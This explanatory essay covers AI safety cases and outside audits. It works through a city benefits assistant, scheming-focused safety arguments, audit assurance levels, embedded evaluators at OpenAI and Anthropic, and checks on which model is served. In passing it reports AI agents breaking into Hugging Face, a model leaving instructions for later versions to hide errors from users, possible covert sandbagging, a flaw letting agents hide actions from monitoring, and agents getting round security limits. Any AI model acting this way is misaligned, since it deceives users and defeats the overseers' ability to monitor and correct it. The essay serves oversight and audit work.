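No single kind of evidence supports the city's whole claim about its benefits assistant, so someone has to combine several kinds and argue that together they are enough. Engineers call such an argument a safety case, and British regulators require one for nuclear power stations and offshore oil platforms. A good safety case makes its weakest part easy to find. But its writer usually wants the system approved and may leave out unfavorable evidence. Outside auditors can correct for this only if they have enough access. Since September 2026, AI companies have begun to let a few evaluators work inside the companies, though OpenAI's terms fall short of what its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised.

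### A safety case for the benefits assistant

A safety case begins with a top claim, usually that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The writer divides this claim into sub-claims that together imply it and gives evidence for each. The writer also lists and answers defeaters, the safety engineering term for doubts that could defeat the argument.

Suppose caseworkers have read 30,000 randomly chosen conversations from the past three months and found no failures. The safety case's top claim is that the assistant will fail in at most 1 in 10,000 conversations over the next three months, a limit the council has accepted. The case might support this claim with five sub-claims.

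| Sub-claim | Evidence | Doubt to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers agree on what counts as a failure | Several of them labelled the same conversations | They may all misread the same benefit rule |
| The failure rate was below the limit | 30,000 clean conversations | Failures may come in bursts that the sample missed |
| Caseworkers notice failures when they read them | They found failures that the city had planted | Real failures may be subtler |
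| The next three months will resemble the last three | Weekly counts of topics and of software users | Claims companies may start sending new agents |
| Residents get the system that the city sampled | Version numbers in the logs | The developer may change the model without notice |

Some of these doubts can be answered with numbers. If caseworkers notice only nine in ten failures, 30,000 clean conversations support an upper limit on the failure rate of 3/(0.9 × 30,000), or 1.1 in 10,000, which is slightly above the city's limit. About 33,300 clean conversations would be enough to meet it.

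The weakest sub-claim is that the next three months will resemble the last three, because it depends on what residents, fraudsters and claims companies will do. Suppose the council puts the chances that the five sub-claims are wrong at 2, 5, 3, 25 and 1 per cent. Its confidence in the whole case can't exceed 75 per cent, however good the rest of the evidence is. It also can't be below 64 per cent, because the chance that at least one sub-claim is wrong is at most the sum of the five, which is 36 per cent. Caseworkers could cut the 5 per cent to 1 per cent by reading another 16,000 conversations, but this would take more than 1,300 hours and the council's confidence still couldn't exceed 75 per cent.

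The city would do better to turn the prediction into a condition. If the assistant fails in 1 in 200 conversations about irregular income and never elsewhere, it reaches the limit when such conversations make up 2 per cent of use. The case could state that the claim lapses if the share of these conversations passes 1.5 per cent in any week. Staff can check this by counting them, but the condition won't cover changes that nobody thought to count.

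### Arguing that a model won't subvert its developer

The city's safety case covers mistakes. Developers of very capable models also have to consider whether a model might secretly work against them, and researchers disagree about how to argue that it won't.

Bloomfield and Rushby would rest the safety case on the simpler guards around a language model, because nobody understands the model itself well enough to rely on it. This approach is weaker against an agent that looks for holes in its guards, as OpenAI's agents did before they broke into Hugging Face. The developer would then have to show that the guards withstand both ordinary faults and a determined attacker.

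*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) sets out three arguments a developer could use in a safety case about scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that the developer didn't intend. The developer could argue that the model isn't capable of scheming, that it couldn't cause serious harm by scheming, or that the controls around it would prevent the harm even if it tried. Evidence that the model is aligned could support any of these arguments. Balesni and colleagues acknowledged that developers could not yet justify many of the assumptions behind them.

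Apollo Research, where several of them worked, now uses four claims that put more weight on what the model tends to do. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes them from the announcement of Apollo's work at OpenAI:

1. Training did not incentivize subversion.
2. Strong evaluations and red teaming do not elicit subversion.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
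4. Reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

Red teaming means deliberately trying to provoke bad behaviour. The second and third claims depend on the fourth, because a clean record is weak evidence if nobody would have noticed an attempt. The fourth also looks the hardest to support, since OpenAI has admitted that it would probably be unable to catch covert sandbagging by Astra. There is also evidence against the first claim, at least for an older model. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI found that during training GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions advising its future versions to hide errors from the user.

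Nobody can check the first claim by testing only the finished model. Apollo Research therefore wants outsiders to examine the training run, including intermediate versions of the model, the tasks and rewards, and how the developer responded to warning signs. The Hugging Face attack supports this view. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never released, so a test before public release would have come too late or not happened at all.

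OpenAI proposed safety cases for training in September 2026, and it describes the new outside assessments of models in training and internal use as "complementing our safety cases". A case for a training run can't work quite like the city's, because the model changes during the run. Before the run starts, the developer can argue only about the tasks, the containment, the monitoring and the conditions for stopping. The developer then has to revise the case as evidence about the model itself comes in, and be willing to stop the run if a sub-claim fails. Bloomfield and Rushby's guards would be most useful at the start of the run, and Apollo's four claims become testable as it goes on.

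### One-sided cases

A safety case can look thorough and still be wrong if its writers set out to justify a decision. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard, although it had a recent safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people preparing the case assumed the aircraft was safe anyway and treated the work as paperwork.

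Selecting evidence is the simplest way to make a case one-sided. Suppose a badly flawed model has an even chance of passing each of ten independent tests. If the developer names five tests in advance and runs only those, the model passes all five about 3 per cent of the time. If the developer instead runs all ten, it can report five passes whenever the model passes at least five, which happens 62 per cent of the time. The two reports would look identical. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that evaluators register their questions, measurements and success criteria before they see any results.

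Bloomfield and Rushby recommend actively searching for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the safety case, and asking whether the evidence would have looked different if the claim were false. This is good advice, but the writer of a safety case can always pick doubts that are easy to answer. The city should therefore pay people who had no part in building the assistant to find doubts, and the city should publish the ones it can't answer.

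*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that regulators should require developers to state and justify the assumptions behind their tests. For example, developers may assume that they have thought of all the important threats, that the test tasks are good stand-ins for the real danger, and that the testers have brought out the model's full abilities. Barnett and Thiergart believe developers can't currently justify many of these assumptions, and they would halt development where the justification is inadequate. A strict version of this rule would stop most work on the most capable models. Even without the rule, stating the assumptions lets readers see what the conclusion depends on.

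### Four levels of audit

A developer's safety case needs a reader who can check it. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell the public how strong a conclusion an audit can support. The level describes how confident the auditor is, not how safe the company is. An auditor could in principle conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are poor.

| Level | What auditors can see | Reliance on the company's word | Scope | Duration | Rough cost |
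|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Several versions of a model through its ordinary interface, and a little internal information | They take most statements at face value | One system | Weeks to a few months | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Some model internals, safety cases, records of decisions, interviews with staff | They check statements against evidence but assume no active deception | One or more systems and the company's practices | Months at least | $1 million or more |
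| AAL-3, high | All models, training data and internal processes | They assume that their monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest | The whole company | Several years | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | The same, with tamper-evident records and surprise inspections | They allow for a company that is trying to deceive them | The whole company and its hardware | Continuous | Several million dollars a year |

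In January 2026 auditors could already work at AAL-1, and Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 to become feasible by the middle of the year. They considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. They thought heavy investment might make AAL-3 possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 possible late that year, but called both dates uncertain. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Apollo had three days with Astra, well short of the few weeks typical of even an AAL-1 audit.

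The higher levels cover whole companies because an accurate finding about one system can mislead people about the company's other systems. An auditor might correctly find that a developer's chat product is well controlled, while the city uses a customised version with a different filter and extra tools. Components that are each safe can also be unsafe together, as when agents working in a team pass instructions to one another and leave out the ethical limits.

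An AAL-2 audit costs too much for most cities to commission alone, but a developer could spread the cost over all its customers. Brundage and colleagues want governments to include audits in their purchasing requirements. A city could refuse to license any model that lacks a recent AAL-2 report. Preferably, it would do this together with other cities, since a developer could afford to lose one customer.

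Even a perfect audit of this kind would leave out some social effects that concern the city. The framework covers misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and "emergent social phenomena" such as addiction to AI or encouragement of self-harm. It isn't designed for changes in the institutions and incentives around a system. An auditor could examine how the assistant affects a resident in despair over a debt, but the growing queue at the appeals office would fall outside the audit, so the city would have to measure it.

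### When findings expire

Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks because developers change models, filters and tools, and users change their behaviour. If each monthly update has a 5 per cent chance of making a finding false, the finding has a 54 per cent chance (0.95¹²) of still being true after a year.

Their remedy is to attach conditions to each finding, such as the model version and safety settings, and to withdraw or downgrade the finding automatically when a condition no longer holds. Auditors would re-examine slow-changing matters, such as how a company makes decisions, once or twice a year. A new release or a serious incident would trigger a separate review, and software would continuously monitor what changes fastest. Illinois's yearly audits suit the slow-changing matters but would be a poor way to check a particular model,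 since OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and its successor in November.

Deciding which changes should invalidate a safety case is hard, and auditors haven't agreed on a threshold for AI. If every correction to the assistant's spelling counted, nobody could keep the city's safety case valid. But if only a new model counted, the city could replace the search tool and keep a certificate based on the old one. The city could start with a simple rule that any change to the model, the instructions, the tools or the benefit rules suspends the sub-claims that depend on it until the assistant passes a fixed set of tests again. Passing wouldn't restore the claim about the failure rate, which needs a new sample of conversations.

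### Evaluators inside the companies

An auditor who visits once a year will miss most of these changes, which is one reason to place evaluators inside companies for longer. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to embed independent evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same and give them "employee-like access". The White House Accord later that month added a looser promise of outside assessment.

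AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, followed on 18 September. It sets five conditions:

- Evaluators are independent. They keep full editorial control, have no other significant business with the company, and receive no payment that depends on their findings.
- Companies embed several organisations with different expertise and let them disagree in public.
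- Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms of access. Companies can redact only for reasons such as privacy and security, and only for a limited time.
- Evaluators have protection against retaliation, including funding that continues after an unflattering report.
- Evaluators have the same access as the company's own highly privileged staff, apart from customers' sensitive data.

Apollo Research published its own principles on 30 September. It wants embedded evaluators to test specific claims and report publicly on each, and argues that meaningful outside testing requires access equivalent to an employee's. Testing specific claims suits a safety case well because an evaluator can report whether the evidence supports each sub-claim.

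Anthropic's first choice of evaluator broke one of the Forum's conditions. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture, which it pays directly and with which it already ran a joint business group. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* reports that in October Anthropic also gave a six-person METR team employee-level access.

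OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo's six researchers will spend four months on their four claims. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities within that run. Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will study models' internals, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

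The assessors have less access than Altman promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that none of the assessors can see OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees. Apollo can speak freely only with staff OpenAI has approved. OpenAI replies that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

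Staff may also be afraid to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), which reprints a CNBC article. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni and Korbak had both worked on the 2024 paper about safety cases for scheming.

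### The first results

METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI for a pilot review between 21 July and 11 August 2026, with access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. They found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They also found a possible way for OpenAI's coding agents to get round security limits and act with all of a user's permissions. OpenAI says it has fixed every flaw that affected the safeguards on its products, but METR and Redwood haven't verified the fixes.

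These findings matter for Apollo's third claim, that models haven't attempted subversion inside the company. If agents could hide hundreds of actions, a clean monitoring record from that period is weaker evidence than it seemed, whether or not any agent used the flaw. Testers who could only send the model messages would have had little chance of finding the flaw.

METR has also reported on how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that AI capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate (range 1.3 to 3 times). METR warned that some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk were redacted from the published version. Although METR had deep access, outsiders therefore have to take part of the argument on trust.

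### Objections to outside audits

Payment is the most familiar problem, because an auditor whose fee doesn't depend on the result may still want to be hired again. In other professions, auditors often treat a client as a threat to their independence if it provides more than 10 or 15 per cent of their fees. An AI auditor could hardly stay below that. Even if all six signatories of the White House Accord were its clients and paid equally, each would provide nearly 17 per cent of its fees, assuming it had no other clients.

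Changing who pays auditors can help. In an experiment by Duflo and colleagues (2013) in the Indian state of Gujarat, some factories had pollution auditors who were randomly assigned, paid from a central pool and subject to spot checks. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit. The experiment changed several things at once, so payment alone may not explain the improvement, and a pollution reading is easier to verify than a claim about alignment. The result is still a good reason for AI companies to pay into a common fund that somebody else distributes. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors at AAL-3 and above to be paid from a source other than the company they audit. Evaluators can also set rules for their own staff. Apollo Research, for example, bars anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluating it.

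Companies' editorial control over audit reports is harder to remove, because they have real secrets to protect. In the pilot with METR and Redwood, OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose the redactions. Apollo's terms are better. OpenAI can't redact a finding just because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. But Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless it confirms the information independently or OpenAI attests to it.

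Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that an independent investigation wouldn't give OpenAI the final say on much of what assessors examine. The magazine's publisher is suing OpenAI. The objection is fair, but even a restricted assessment can be informative if readers know its restrictions. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors count it against a company when it refuses access without a good reason. The city could treat any sub-claim that the auditor wasn't allowed to check as unsupported.

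There are also too few auditors. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", and pointed out that large banks have teams of resident examiners. Two researchers did find serious flaws at OpenAI in three weeks, so a small team can show that a safeguard is broken, but it can't look in enough places to show that the rest work. Specialist firms could share the work under a lead auditor, and AI systems could do some of the reading. However, Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, said the output of his team's AI systems was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

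Finally, auditors lack mature tests and agreed criteria for AI, which limits what they can conclude about a model's hidden tendencies. They can still check whether a company ran the tests it promised, followed its own release rules and acted on warnings, since this requires records and interviews more than new science. Unfortunately, as thezvi points out, none of OpenAI's four assessments covers whether the company keeps its own safety commitments.

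### Confirming which model is in service

An audit of one model is of little use to residents if the developer serves them a different one. The developer might switch to a compressed version to save money, or send some users' questions to a smaller model at busy times. Outsiders have several ways to check which model is being served, and the cheaper ones require more trust in the developer.

The auditor's simplest check is to ask the tested model and the public service the same questions many times and see whether the answers follow the same pattern. Suppose the tested model recommends applying for a certain payment 60 per cent of the time, and a substitute model does so 50 per cent of the time. If the service always uses the substitute, about 400 replies from each would probably reveal the difference, by the rule of thumb for comparing two groups. If the service sends only one question in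 ten to the substitute, the gap shrinks to one percentage point and the auditor needs nearly 40,000 replies from each.

Such a test usually costs little and needs no cooperation from the company running the service. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) used one on 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, and 11 gave answers that didn't match those from the weights Meta had published. But a match shows only that the service and the reference model behave alike on the questions asked. A developer that recognised the auditor's account could serve the tested model to that account and a different one to everyone else, so the auditor should use ordinary accounts and questions.

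Signed records are even cheaper. A standard program computes a short code, or hash, from the model's file of weights. Changing even one number in the file changes the hash, and in practice nobody can construct a different file with the same hash. The auditor records the hash of the tested model, and the developer signs a daily statement giving the hash of the model in service. The city can do the same for its instructions, its search tool and its copy of the benefit rules. A signature proves that the developer made the statement and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the statement was true. A false statement would still be useful evidence in court.

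Secure hardware can reduce this reliance on the developer's word. Some processors calculate a hash of the software and the model as they load, then sign it with a key built into the chip. The city's computer checks the signature and the hash before sending a question. If the chip's protections hold, this proves that a genuine chip loaded the approved files. The developer needs suitable processors and must adapt its systems, but the model usually runs only slightly slower. The protections can fail. In 2025 an attack called TEE.fail extracted signing keys from some processors using equipment that cost under $1,000. The attacker needed physical access to the machine, which the company running the servers always has.

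The same hardware can protect both the developer's secrets and the evaluator's. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that evaluators need to keep their test questions private because a developer that sees them can train on them. A secure processor can run the model on the questions without revealing the model to the evaluator or the questions to the developer. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried this, but only with small systems that weren't in real use, according to Brundage and colleagues.

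Cryptographic proofs don't require trust in the chip. The developer first publishes a commitment that fixes the weights without revealing them. With each reply, it can then prove that these weights produced the reply from the given question, again without revealing them. These proofs take a lot of computing time. Sun, Li and Zhang (2024) reported that their system, zkLLM, could prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. At 15 minutes per reply, proving all 20 million replies that the city's assistant writes in a month would keep almost 7,000 processors running around the clock, and leading commercial models are probably much larger.

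Spot checks would take far less computation than proving every reply. The developer commits to each reply as it sends it, and the auditor later picks 300 at random and demands proofs. If 1 per cent of the replies came from another model, there is about a 95 per cent chance that the developer would be unable to prove at least one of the 300. At 15 minutes each, the proofs would take 75 hours. This is a low estimate because long replies need more computation, but it suggests that computing time need not rule out the method for smaller models.

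These methods can show which model is running, but not whether it behaves well. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI released in April 2025 had passed its tests but flattered users, and a perfect proof of identity would have confirmed only that users were getting the tested model. The check also has to cover the city's whole system, not just the model. In the city's safety case, it supports only the sub-claim that residents get the system the city sampled, which is the sub-claim the council already doubted least.
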